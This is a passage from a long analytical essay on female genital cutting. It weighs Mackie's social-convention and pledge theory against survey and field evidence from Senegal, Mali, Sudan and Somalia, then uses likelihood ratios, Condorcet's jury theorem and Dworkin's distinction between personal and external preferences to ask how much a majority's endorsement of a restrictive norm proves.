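In Mali, 86 per cent of women who have undergone cutting favour it, compared with 15 per cent of women who have not. This gap may owe as much to where women live as to whether they were cut, because uncut women live mostly in the north, where few families practise cutting. In the Gao region, 1 per cent of women have undergone cutting and 2 per cent think that religion requires it, while in Kayes, in the west, the figures are 96 and 77 per cent. The gap therefore does not by itself show that women come to approve of cutting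 because they have undergone it.

### Why no family can stop alone

*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) compares infibulation with the Chinese custom of binding girls' feet to keep them small. Mackie argues that both began in highly unequal empires, where powerful men kept many women and wanted to be sure that the children were theirs. Lower-status families copied the custom so that their daughters could marry up, and in time every respectable family required it of a bride. The practice could then continue even after the original reason had disappeared. Mackie calls the result a convention, a practice that each person follows because the others do, as drivers keep to one side of the road.

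He also describes a "belief trap", a belief that people cannot test because testing it would be too risky. A mother who thinks that uncut girls grow up unfaithful or unclean could test this by leaving her own daughter uncut, but if she were right, she would have ruined the girl. Where every woman has been cut, she has no uncut neighbour to learn from either.

Mackie attributes the rapid end of footbinding in China to three tactics. Reformers taught people about its harms, told them that the rest of the world did without it, and formed associations of parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Big Think's *How to Change Society* repeats his example of a large group of families south of Beijing, in which 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did. Mackie recommended the same tactics against female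 genital cutting in Africa.

### The pledge in numbers

Suppose that 100 families marry their children to one another. A daughter's marriage is worth 10 to her family, and cutting her costs the family 4 in pain, danger and fees. A cut girl is sure to marry. An uncut girl can marry only into a family that has also stopped cutting, so her chance of marriage equals the share of families that have stopped, written s:

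value of a cut daughter = 10 − 4 = 6
value of an uncut daughter = 10 × s

A family does better by stopping only if s is above 0.6, meaning more than 60 families have already stopped. If a health worker convinces all 100 families that cutting is more dangerous than they had thought, and they now put its cost at 6, a cut daughter is worth only 4 and the threshold falls to 40 families.

| Families that have stopped | Value of an uncut daughter | Value of a cut daughter before the visits | Value of a cut daughter after the visits |
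|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 70 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The health worker has changed every family's mind about cutting, but none has stopped. Each family expects the others to continue, so it compares a payoff of 0.1 for leaving its daughter uncut with 4 for cutting her, and cuts. If 30 families agree to stop, their daughters are still worse off than if they had been cut, so the families abandon the agreement. If 45 agree, each does better than before, and so does each further family that joins, until all 100 have stopped and each has a payoff of 10. Before the visits, when the payoff for cutting was 6, an agreement among 45 families would have failed. Mackie's remedy therefore needs both the teaching and the pledge, and the families must make the pledge in public so that each can see that enough of the others mean it.

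This differs from pluralistic ignorance. In the Saudi experiment, telling men what other men privately thought was enough to change some of their behaviour. Here, every family could know that all the others dislike cutting and still continue it, because each family's decision depends on what the others will do.

The size of the group also matters. If the 100 families form one village and take brides from two other villages of the same size, a pledge by 45 families covers only 15 per cent of the possible matches, and an uncut daughter is worth 1.5.

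### From Malicounda Bambara to thousands of declarations

Tostan, an organisation that the American educator Molly Melching founded in Senegal in 1991, arrived at the same method without having heard of Mackie. It held long courses in local languages on reading, hygiene, problem-solving, women's health and human rights for villagers, most of whom had never been to school. In July 1997 the women who had taken the course in Malicounda Bambara announced in front of journalists that their village would stop cutting its girls.

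Neighbouring villages were angry, and some of the women's own relatives felt betrayed. Demba Diawara, an imam from a nearby village, told Melching that a village could not decide this alone, because its people married into other villages. He walked from village to village to talk to his relatives, and in February 1998 representatives of 13 villages made a joint declaration at Diabougou. Mackie learned of this in the summer of 1998 and recognised his pledge associations in it. By 2019 Tostan counted more than 8,800 communities in eight countries that had made such declarations, and the UN agencies had adopted the method for their own programmes.

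### Declared and measured abandonment

A declaration is only what people at a ceremony say about the future, so it is weaker evidence than a count of girls who have been cut. Several studies have compared Tostan villages with others. *A realist synthesis of controlled studies to determine the effectiveness of interventions* covers eight programmes, including three in Senegal, Mali and Burkina Faso that used Tostan's courses. In the Malian study, opposition to cutting rose among the 132 participants from five villages. Only 8 per cent had opposed it at the start, compared with 25 per cent of the comparison group, so Tostan had evidently not picked villages that were already convinced. But because the two groups started so far apart, it is hard to say how opinion in those villages would have moved without the courses.

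The Senegalese evidence is stronger. In a 2009 study, Nafissatou Diop and Ian Askew compared villages in southern Senegal before and after the courses with villages that had none. Women in the programme villages reported less cutting among daughters aged ten and under after the courses, while women in the comparison villages did not report a decline. UNICEF evaluators who returned eight to ten years later to villages that had declared abandonment also found much less cutting there than elsewhere, though it had not ended.

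Neither study assigned villages at random, and both relied on mothers' reports about their daughters. Senegal had banned cutting in 1999, and as the Ethiopian list experiments showed, people under a ban may hide their support. *Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa* notes that village chiefs can fine families that join a plan to abandon cutting and then break it. Fines may help a pledge hold by raising the cost of cutting, but they also give mothers a reason to hide that their daughters were cut.

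The small fall in cutting between Senegal's 2005 and 2010–11 surveys does not show that the declarations achieved little. *Trends in female genital mutilation/cutting in Senegal* analyses both surveys, which found that 28 per cent and then 26 per cent of women had undergone cutting. The youngest women in the later survey were born around 1995, and girls who undergo cutting in Senegal mostly do so in early childhood. Most of those women had therefore already undergone it, or escaped it, by the time the villagers gathered at Diabougou. Any effect would show up among girls aged 15 to 19 only in the 2010s and later. In a 2025 analysis cited in the UNFPA–UNICEF Joint Programme's *2025 Annual Report*, Senegal moved from the group of countries with no significant progress for this age group to the group with some.

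The Joint Programme counts 43,344 communities that have declared abandonment since 2008, a fifth of its target for 2030. It has also compared the number of declarations in each of 18 countries with that country's target.

| Fall in cutting among girls aged 15–19 | Countries | Declarations as a share of the 2030 target (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria | 900% |
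| Significant but smaller | Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Guinea, Mauritania, Senegal, Sudan, Yemen | 48% |
| Not significant | Five countries, including Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Somalia | 22% |

Programme staff conclude that mobilising communities drives the decline, in contrast to training health workers, which exceeded its targets by the most in the countries with no significant decline. The pattern fits Mackie's theory but is weak evidence for it. The trends cover about 30 years, but the count of declarations starts in 2008, and in countries such as Kenya much of the decline came before then. Villages may also be more willing to declare abandonment where cutting is already becoming less common. A country that has reached 900 per cent of its target probably had a target that was far too low.

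Mali provides a clearer test. Between 2014 and 2017, 1,657 Malian communities made public declarations and set up committees to monitor them, according to the Orchid Project, a charity that works to end cutting. The charity says the Joint Programme itself reported very little change in practice or attitudes. In surveys that included girls born after the declarations, the share of girls under 15 who had been cut fell only from 73 per cent in 2018 to 70 per cent in 2023–24.

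### The missing divide in Sudan

If cutting is a convention like the one in the numerical example, communities should end up with either nearly everyone cutting or hardly anyone. In a village where 20 families have stopped, those families should start again, and in one where 70 have stopped, the other 30 should stop too. A map of cutting should therefore show the two kinds of village side by side.

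Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, economists at the University of Zurich, looked for this divide in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira (*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, 2015). To avoid relying on parents' answers, they collected data on girls starting primary school. Families there often have a girl cut in the summer before she starts and paint her feet with henna to mark it. According to Quartz's *We don’t really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters*, the researchers counted girls with henna on their feet and girls who said they had been cut. The communities' cutting rates were spread across the middle of the range, with no gap between high and low. Efferson told Quartz that families who cut their daughters live right next to families who don't.

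Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, told the University of Zurich that a declaration might attract only the families already inclined to stop, while the others continue for private reasons, such as religious ones. Suppose that, of the 100 families in the numerical example, 20 dislike cutting so much that they will stop whatever the others do, 30 will stop once 40 have, and 50 believe that God requires it and will never stop just because their neighbours do. Without a pledge, only the 20 stop. A pledge by the 20 alone changes nothing, even if the ceremony looks impressive. If the 20 and the 30 pledge together, the pledge holds, but the other 50 families keep cutting.

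The economist interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* studied five generations of women and found that almost every household has its own threshold for abandoning cutting. One household might stop when half the community has, another only when 70 per cent has. In communities with such a mix of thresholds, the practice can settle at any level between universal cutting and complete abandonment.

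### How Mackie's side can answer

Mackie had already broadened the theory before the Sudanese data appeared. *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices* (Mackie and LeJeune 2009) describes cutting as a social norm that people uphold with many rewards and punishments, of which marriage is only one. Research in Senegal and The Gambia by Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues supports this change, finding that cutting mattered less for getting a husband than for winning acceptance from other women, especially older ones who could exclude or mock an uncut bride. This resembles the power of mothers-in-law over younger wives that Kandiyoti describes.

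His defenders can also say that a village is the wrong unit. Families in the same street may marry into different circles, and a street where two circles meet would look mixed even if everyone within each circle agreed about cutting. Efferson and colleagues could not rule this out from their count without knowing who marries whom. Defenders might reply instead that Sudan had seen decades of campaigning, and that the researchers studied its villages midway through a change. That is less convincing, because a village that passes its tipping point should abandon cutting quickly, and it would be a coincidence to find so many villages partway through at once.

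The strict version of the model, in which every family has the same reason to cut and the same threshold, is inconsistent with the Sudanese data, but the weaker claim that some families cut partly because others do fits the data well enough. Efferson told Dewedar, who was writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, that his team had not tested any interventions and could not say that one worked better than another.

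### Films that stage an argument

If families in the same village already disagree about cutting, a campaigner can let local people hear that disagreement without bringing in new values from outside. In *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting* (2016), the Zurich group of Vogt, Efferson and colleagues tested this approach with four entertaining films they made about an extended Sudanese family. One film left cutting out. In the other three, the relatives argued over whether to cut the family's girls. One film covered health and religious values, another covered marriage prospects, and the third covered both.

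In two experiments, the researchers showed the films to randomly chosen audiences and then measured attitudes with an implicit association test, this time pairing uncut girls with good or bad words. The test is harder to fake than a survey answer in a country where campaigners have made it obvious which answer they want. The films about cutting all improved attitudes towards uncut girls, and the film combining the two kinds of argument had the most lasting effect.

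The experiments measured attitudes over a short period, not what families did, so the audiences may still have cut their daughters. The results also do not count clearly against Mackie, because the film with the most lasting effect dealt with marriage as well as values, which is roughly consistent with part of his theory.

### Somalia's milder cut

Almost every woman in Somalia has undergone cutting. Older women mostly underwent infibulation, but families have increasingly chosen a milder cut for their daughters. In *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2021) ask whether the milder cut is a step towards ending cutting or a lasting new norm. They model families choosing among infibulation, the milder cut and no cutting, apply the model to survey data from Somalia, and warn that promoting an intermediate option may have unintended effects.

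A much simplified example shows how it can go either way. Marriage is again worth 10, and the harm is 6 for infibulation and 2 for the milder cut. Where everyone infibulates, a family's payoff is 4. If people regard a girl with the milder cut as a slightly worse match, worth 7, her family's payoff is 5, so a family gains by switching on its own and needs no pledge. Once everyone has switched, the payoff is 8. Whether families then stop cutting altogether depends on how people who practise the milder cut regard an uncut girl. If they consider her a match worth 9, families will stop one by one. If they put her at 7, no family will stop alone, and the milder cut becomes the new convention.

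The milder cut also makes the pledge less attractive. Under infibulation, a village that stopped together would have raised the value of each daughter from 4 to 10. With the milder cut, stopping together would raise it only from 8 to 10, and elders may reasonably wonder whether the smaller gain is worth a quarrel with their relatives.

Girls who would otherwise have undergone infibulation still benefit greatly. A 2006 WHO study of 28,393 women giving birth in six African countries found that babies of women with type I cutting were 15 per cent more likely to die around the time of birth than babies of uncut women. The increase was 32 per cent for type II and 55 per cent for type III, which is infibulation. Campaigners who refuse to welcome any change short of complete abandonment would have to explain to a Somali mother why that difference should not count, while those who welcome a shift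 to a milder cut have to consider whether they are helping to make it respectable.

### Women who defend the practice

Mackie's theory is a sympathetic account of women who support cutting, treating them as caught in a situation they did not make. Some of these women reject that sympathy. Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist from a Sierra Leonean family in the United States, was an adult university student when she travelled to Sierra Leone to undergo cutting as part of her initiation into Bondo, the society that initiates girls into womanhood among her people, the Kono. Her essay *Rites and Wrongs* (2000) describes an institution run by women, in which older women hold real authority and which exists alongside an equivalent initiation for boys. She found the cutting extremely painful but, having had sexual experience beforehand, denies that it spoiled her sex life. She resents being told that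 she has been mutilated and doesn't know it.

Ahmadu meets most of the criteria philosophers have proposed for treating a preference as authoritative. She was educated and could have refused without anyone in Washington shunning her. Neither Elster's fox nor a patriarchal bargain describes her well. Her case shows that an informed woman can endorse cutting out of conviction.

It shows less about Mali, where most girls who are cut are cut before they are ten. Other women from within the culture oppose cutting. The Institute for Security Studies' *Malian women resist renewed support for female genital mutilation* reports that Aoua Kéita, a Malian midwife and lawmaker, pressed for a ban when the country drew up its 1962 marriage code. Opposition in Mali therefore dates back at least to the early years of independence, so it is wrong to call it a foreign import.

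Ahmadu and other academics broadened the criticism in *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign* (2025), published in the Journal of Medical Ethics. They argue that campaigners tell one standard story about very different practices, which has led officials to treat migrant families as suspects, made women distrust doctors and silenced people in the communities who hold more mixed views. They also point to a double standard, since Western clinics offer women cosmetic genital surgery that is not usually called mutilation.

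Some of this is persuasive. The types of cutting do differ, and "mutilation" is a poor word to use when starting a conversation with a woman who has been cut. A clinic that frightens away pregnant Somali women does harm whatever one thinks of infibulation. But these are objections to how governments and campaigners behave, and a person can accept all of them and still want the practice to end. One could answer the charge of a double standard just as easily by being stricter about cosmetic surgery, particularly on teenagers, as by being more relaxed about cutting. The WHO's figures on babies' deaths do not depend on personal accounts, though they come from hospital births and so leave out women who deliver at home.

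### When practice and approval come apart

Demographers usually ask women whether the practice of cutting as a whole should continue. A mother who would cut her daughter only because her neighbours cut theirs would probably answer no, since she would be pleased if everyone stopped. Guinea-Bissau seems to fit this pattern, as most women there oppose the practice, yet a great many girls are still cut. A developer who inferred women's values from what families do there would wrongly conclude that most women support cutting.

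By the same reasoning, Mali is harder to explain with Mackie's account. A woman who was merely trapped would have no reason to tell an interviewer that cutting should continue, yet four in five women there say so. Two-thirds of Malian women think their religion requires it. Some of the other support may come from a belief trap, since a woman in Kayes has hardly any uncut neighbours who could show her that her fears are groundless. Fear of ostracism could also account for some of it. Adu Mohammed, a mother in the Afar region of Ethiopia, wanted her daughter to be cut although her husband, an imam, had publicly opposed the practice. She asked him, "Do you want our daughter to be an outcast?" The Joint Programme presents her story as one of its successes, so it is not a random case, but PTV News' *More than 230-M female genital mutilation survivors worldwide* reports the same explanation from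 a UNICEF official, who said that mothers remember the pain but sometimes think it less than the shame.

Comparing Mali and Burkina Faso gives some evidence of what these women would think in other circumstances, because people on either side of the border have similar histories. Kudo, an economist at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, found that the two countries had remarkably similar rates of cutting among people born before Burkina Faso's government began to campaign against it. Today Burkinabé of every generation, including those who grew up when the rates were similar, are much more averse to cutting than Malians are. Kudo suspects that this change in what people want caused the decline in Burkina Faso, which is closer to Efferson's view than to Mackie's.

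Many women in Burkina Faso have thus turned against cutting, though they were cut themselves and their mothers presumably approved. This shows that having been cut doesn't by itself lead women to support the practice, as most Malian women do. It doesn't prove that the Malian women are wrong. They could reply that the Burkinabé have merely had more propaganda, and the dispute over the Haryana classes shows how little an outsider can say to that without an argument about the harm itself.

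People now even try to fake the size of that majority. After a Malian organisation put up posters against cutting in Bamako one August, anonymous accounts responded with a campaign showing smiling men in front of the national colours saying yes to excision. According to the Institute for Security Studies, journalists and Malian feminists traced much of it to accounts posting AI-generated images, apparently to make it look like a mass movement. Some of the men said nobody had asked to use their faces. Most of the others defended the campaign, so some of its support was real, though nobody has managed to work out how much. A family waiting to see whether its neighbours would abandon cutting could easily have taken the campaign as a sign that they would not.

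## What a majority's endorsement is evidence for

A survey cannot show why four in five Malian women want cutting to continue, but a developer can still judge how much evidence their agreement provides by asking how many women would give the same answer if cutting were bad for them.

### How much one answer proves

An answer supports a claim only if people would give it more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the answer if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the answer is not evidence either way.

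Take the claim that a norm serves the women who live under it, meaning that they are better off with it than without it. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that 80 per cent of women would endorse a norm that served them, and that 70 per cent would endorse one that did not, because dissent is costly. A developer who has no idea which kind of norm he is looking at starts with an even guess. He then hears one woman endorse it. Among 100 women under a norm that serves them and 100 under one that does not, 150 would endorse, and 80 of those live under the norm that serves them:

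chance that the norm serves women = 80 / (80 + 70) = 0.53, or 53 per cent

Her answer has hardly changed his view. Now suppose that women have gained wages, schooling and somewhere else to live, so that few of them still need to endorse a norm that is bad for them.

| Invented case | Would endorse a norm that serves them | Would endorse a norm that does not | Likelihood ratio | An even guess becomes | A guess of one in five becomes |
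|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent is costly | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 22% |
| Options have widened | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% | 47% |

When women have more options, fewer of them endorse the norm, even among those it serves, but each endorsement is much stronger evidence that the norm serves the woman who gives it. A developer who looks for places where most women endorse a norm may therefore be relying on the endorsements that are the weakest evidence.

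Adaptation, bargaining, fear of the interviewer and a habit of reporting local rules all raise the share of women who would endorse a norm that does not serve them. The developer doesn't need to know which explanation fits which woman, but does need some idea of how common they are overall, and nobody has measured that for a real norm. The experiments with bank accounts and scholarships show that women's answers change with their options, but not whether the old norm served the women who endorsed it.

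Rejections are evidence too. When women are under strong pressure to agree, 20 per cent of those whom the norm serves would reject it, against 30 per cent of those whom it does not serve, so one rejection cancels about three endorsements. If the pressure in some country were this strong, a bare majority like Pakistan's 52 per cent on universities would count against the norm, because pressure alone should have produced more agreement than that.

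### Why a thousand answers can be worth one

Surveys question thousands of women, and their answers can add up to strong evidence even if each is weak, provided they are independent. This means that once we know whether the norm serves women, one woman's answer tells us nothing more about the next woman's. The likelihood ratios then multiply. If ten women in a row endorse the norm in the costly case, the developer's probability that it serves women rises from 50 to 79 per cent, and after thirty it reaches 98 per cent. But if a single cause settles all the answers, such as one preacher whom everybody follows, the first endorsement makes the rest certain. Thirty endorsements, or a majority of any size, then leave the developer at 53 per cent.

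The best-known argument for trusting majorities depends on the same condition. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority verdict is right about 65 per cent of the time in a jury of three, 75 per cent in a jury of eleven and about 98 per cent in a jury of 101, and it approaches certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions, that bigger groups do better and that enormous ones are infallible, as controversial.

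In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List explain why the probability that a majority is right levels off below certainty, however large the jury. Jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors does not help. Women in the Kayes region of Mali, who have hardly any uncut neighbours, are in a similar position. A survey of ten thousand of them would measure precisely how widely they share a belief about uncut girls, but would add almost no evidence about whether the belief is true.

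Even if the women of Kayes make up their own minds about what they have heard, as a defender might reply, their majority could still be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension. We can make the women's answers look independent by taking their shared surroundings as given and considering only how they differ within them. But we can then no longer assume that each woman is more likely to be right than wrong, because the surroundings may be misleading. In the invented case, only 30 per cent of women reject a norm that does not serve them, so under Condorcet's theorem a larger survey makes a mistaken majority more likely. Most women would endorse the norm whether it was good or bad, so a developer could not tell which from a majority alone. The developer would also need to know to expect 80 per cent endorsement for a good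 norm and 70 per cent for a bad one, and be able to see which figure the survey came closer to.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe as its main metaphysical assumption in a later version of their survey. Whether infibulation endangers babies is clearly such a question. But someone who thinks a norm is right in Somalia simply because Somalis accept it cannot use the theorem, because on that view there is no separate fact for the majority to get right.

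Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from women in different circumstances. Worldwide, 94 per cent of women say that women should be free to work outside the home, including women with and without jobs, in rich and poor countries. It is hard to think of one pressure that would produce the same answer from all of them, though a wish to sound modern to an interviewer might explain part of the agreement.

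### Three claims in one answer

A woman who agrees that a wife should obey her husband may mean any of three things:

- obedience is good for the wives who accept it
- she wishes to obey her own husband
- other wives should have to obey theirs

The likelihood ratio concerns whether obedience is good for wives. A woman's own word is close to conclusive about what she wishes for herself, provided the interviewer asked about that and she felt free to answer. The claim about other wives needs a reason that applies to women who disagree. Accepting the fifth premise, that an assistant may apply a majority's view to every woman, means treating evidence for claims about the women who agreed as proof of the claim about everyone else.

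Defenders of the premise can appeal to prediction or to democracy. "Yes" is the better guess about whether an unknown Pakistani woman thinks university matters more for boys, but it is wrong about 48 women in every 100. Even a correct guess about her opinion gives her no reason to hold it. The appeal to democracy works best for matters that need a single rule, such as traffic. University places don't need one, since one woman can get a degree while her neighbour chooses not to. The women who answered the World Values Survey also didn't think they were voting on what their neighbours might do.

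### Preferences about other people's lives

In a 1976 essay on university admissions in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced the usual terms for distinguishing preferences about one's own life from preferences about other people's. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while an external preference is about how goods and opportunities go to others. Suppose that 30 of the 100 women in a village want to sell fish in the market, 15 do not mind either way, and 55 do not want to sell fish and think no woman should. A ban wins by 55 to 30 if an official counts every preference, but if he counts only personal preferences, 30 women want to sell and the ban gives the other 70 nothing they would use.

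Dworkin thinks adding up preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals, counting each person's wishes whatever anyone thinks of her. He leaves out external preferences because they would undermine that equality. If they counted too, the fish seller's chances would depend on whether her neighbours approve of her. One of his own examples is a moralistic prejudice against professional women, which he thinks a law school may not count when deciding whom to admit.

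He does not think that external preferences are bad. Replying to letters in The New York Review of Books a few months later, he said that nobody could be a liberal without holding some. He argued that the popularity of such preferences does not justify a policy, which has to stand on its merits. A villager who says that men harass women traders has given a reason that others can check, and that reason does not become better when 54 more women agree with her.

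The strongest objection came from another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, who thought that Dworkin's rule fails to treat people as equals. A devout villager may care far more about the modesty of her village than about her own income, yet the rule would count only her preference about income. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, thinks that Dworkin's complaint about "double counting" begs the question, because it persuades only people who already believe that external preferences should not count. Chang adds that the rule goes too far. If someone lives frugally so that others can have more, the rule would disregard that wish and give a planner a reason to make her consume more. Chang still keeps a version of the distinction, arguing that an observer who cared equally about everyone would give no weight to wishes that deny others equal concern.

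Dworkin replied to Hart that preferences are not like votes, because a person's wishes about other people's lives do not reduce the weight of her wishes about her own. The devout villager can still dress, work and pray as she likes, and loses only a say over how the fish seller lives. Hart's objection succeeds only if having that say is part of being treated as an equal, which the fish seller has good reason to deny.

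The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded fewer preferences than Dworkin. He held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her, but he refused to count sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help her hurt another. Excluding these motives removes very little support for restrictive norms, because a mother who has her daughter cut, or a grandmother who tells a bride to obey, usually acts out of love or duty. According to Chang, Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded.

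Harsanyi also set aside wishes based on false beliefs or on emotions that cloud judgement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Harsanyi starts from the choices people actually make and then removes some of them. Somebody would have to decide which of a woman's wishes she would still have if she were calm and well informed. Critics of Nussbaum's list of capabilities raised the same difficulty.

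The philosopher Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering". In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, he observes that a theory that counts only satisfaction cannot distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism. One remedy is to give people rights, which block certain decisions after officials have counted every preference. Goodin would rather exclude some preferences from the count, because officials who weigh a wish to humiliate someone have already shown her disrespect, even if a right protects her in the end. He tries to justify the exclusion by appealing to people's other preferences. A woman may wish that she did not despise her unveiled neighbours, or she may be glad to ignore her own meddlesome wishes if others ignore theirs.

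Goodin also expects people to launder their own preferences when they decide things together. He cites observers of Thai village meetings, who found that people voted on public works with more regard for the community than they had said they would. This part of his account seems the weakest when applied to restrictive norms. In a village whose shared values keep women out of the market, a public meeting would filter out the wrong wishes, since a woman who privately wants a stall would vote for the ban because that is the respectable thing to do. Goodin would see this vote as coming from her better self, but it may be what Kuran called preference falsification.

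### A veil, a marriage and a daughter

A woman who wants to wear a veil has a personal preference, and she needs no majority to justify it. A preference for a law that makes every woman veil is external, because it concerns what other women do. The two can be hard to separate. Some women may want to veil only where most others do, because they would otherwise feel conspicuous. Dworkin discussed a similar case, a white student who wants only white classmates. The student's preference is about his own company, but it usually depends on contempt for black people. A preference for veiled company need not involve contempt, so it deserves more weight than the student's.

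Support for a general rule that wives should obey is mostly an external preference. But a mother-in-law who relies on a young bride's work has a personal stake in the rule. The Jordanian housewife who wants men to have first claim on jobs also has a personal stake, because her husband's wage feeds her children. These preferences still count under Dworkin's distinction, but they have to be weighed against the equally personal preferences of the bride and the unemployed woman engineer. A count of endorsements does not measure what each side stands to lose, and it includes women the rule does not affect.

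A mother who has her daughter cut is not only living by a norm herself, because the girl lives with the result. Ahmadu chose cutting for herself as an adult, whereas a mother who decides for a six-year-old is not acting on a preference about her own life. Parents make many decisions for their children, including about vaccinations and religious upbringing, so the lack of consent alone does not make the choice wrong. But a parent's authority rests largely on acting for the child's good. For a majority of mothers' endorsement to support cutting, it would have to be good evidence that cutting benefits girls, and in Kayes it is very weak evidence. The WHO's figures on babies' deaths are evidence against a benefit, and a girl who later disagrees cannot undo what her mother chose.

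### Norms that people can only share

Some supporters of restrictive norms would reject this division. A woman who wants to raise her children where modesty is normal cannot get that just by dressing modestly herself. The legal philosopher Robert George makes a similar argument about pornography in *Private Acts, Public Interests*, where he quotes Dworkin's concession that a right to pornography would limit people's power to "influence the conditions of their own and their children's development". Leaving everyone free to choose also shapes a society, and people who wanted a different one lose something.

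This is a serious reply, and it shows that the devout villager has an interest in what her neighbours do. But the fish seller has an interest in the shared norms too, and the two women would not lose equally. The devout villager has to live among people she disapproves of if the market opens to women, whereas the fish seller loses her income if it stays closed. In his later work on pornography, Dworkin proposed a test for preferences that mix wishes for oneself with disapproval of others. The majority may impose a restriction if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. For instance, it could keep indecent posters off the high street but could not ban people from reading pornography in private. By the same test, a village could ask for modest dress at its festivals but could not keep women from going to university.

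The reply also weakens the case for trusting the surveys. If norms are valuable only when people share them, a woman's answer depends on what she expects everyone else to do. The families Mackie describes cut their daughters because other families did, and many would have been glad if everyone had stopped. To learn which norms such women want, an interviewer would have to ask them to choose between whole ways of life, such as a village where every girl is cut and one where none is. The usual question, whether the practice should continue, comes close to this but leaves each woman to imagine the alternative, which in Kayes she has probably never seen.

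A community can often keep much of what its members value without binding those who disagree. In villages in north-west Bangladesh, women were much more willing to accept factory work than selling fish in the market. A workshop staffed by women would let a devout villager keep the modest company she wants and let her neighbour earn a wage.

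## Women's movements and survey majorities as rival authorities

Under the second premise, women's own views should weigh most on norms that restrict women, but the premise doesn't specify which women. A developer who wants to know what women in a country think about inheritance or genital cutting can read a survey or consult a women's organisation, and the answers will often differ. Some women's organisations may also support the restriction.

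### Numbers and knowledge

Surveys can reach women with no public voice because interviewers choose households at random. Activists, who are not chosen this way, are often urban and educated, and their organisations are often funded from abroad. Somji (2025), in *Navigating the politics of backlash*, a study for the British think tank ODI Global, reports that many Gambian groups defending a ban on female genital cutting receive money from UN agencies, European governments and foundations, most of them European or American.

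Activists, however, often know more than survey respondents. A woman who runs a shelter has seen what happened to hundreds of wives who complained, while a respondent may know of two or three. Members of an organisation may argue over a question for years, while a respondent has a few seconds and a short list of answers. Where dissent is risky, a woman's public disagreement is also strong evidence of what she thinks, because few people risk threats for a view they do not hold.

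Making sacrifices for a cause proves only that a woman is sincere, and Gambians who keep performing genital cutting despite the risk of prison are sincere too. The shelter worker's knowledge is also skewed, because women in happy marriages do not come to her.

The objection about foreign money is weaker than it looks, because a donor can decide which groups have an office and which subjects they work on without changing what their members believe. A useful test is whether a group would hold its view without the grant. The Gambia Committee on Traditional Practices (GAMCOTRAP) has campaigned against cutting since 1984, including during years when the country's president called such campaigners enemies of Islam.

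### Women against the vote

In 1895 Massachusetts held an advisory referendum on whether women should vote in town and city elections, and allowed women to take part. Susan B. Anthony and Ida Husted Harper's *History of Woman Suffrage* (1902), the suffragists' own record, reports that women voted 22,204 to 864 in favour (96 per cent), while men voted 186,976 to 86,970 against. But only about 4 per cent of eligible women voted. Opponents of suffrage had urged women to stay away, and afterwards counted the absent women as their supporters. This let each side claim a majority, suffragists among the women who voted and opponents among all eligible women. Some of the absent women were surely opposed, but others were indifferent, unregistered or afraid of a quarrel at home.

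A few years before the First World War, Britain's Women's National Anti-Suffrage League canvassed women who could already vote in local elections, most of them widows or single women. Of 135,481 women, 47,286 opposed giving women the parliamentary vote, 21,725 supported it, 9,404 were neutral and 57,066 did not reply. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. However, the League had an interest in the result, and suffragists who ran their own canvasses reported majorities in favour.

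If the League's figures were right, a British developer of the time who followed the second premise would have had to side with the League. Yet a woman who did not want a vote could choose not to use it, so her opposition mostly concerned what other women might do, which makes it an external preference in Dworkin's sense. The League's members also claimed a personal stake. They thought women had influence over questions such as schools and poor relief because they stood outside party politics, and that they would lose this standing if they got the vote.

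Opponents of women's suffrage proved partly right that women lacked interest in voting. In *Counting Women's Ballots* (2016), Kevin Corder and Christina Wolbrecht estimate that about 36 per cent of eligible women voted in the 1920 presidential election in the ten American states they studied, against 68 per cent of men. Women's turnout ranged from 6 per cent in Virginia, where the rules made voting hard, to 57 per cent in Kentucky. Many women evidently did not want to vote or could not easily do so, but millions who did want to vote had needed other people's permission.

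The leaders of the anti-suffrage campaign were no more typical of women than the suffragists were. The novelist Mary Ward, who helped found Britain's anti-suffrage league, was rich and famous and spoke on public platforms. Women who organise against women's freedoms are often unusually free themselves, as Phyllis Schlafly was when she campaigned against the Equal Rights Amendment.

### Rival marches in Morocco and Tunisia

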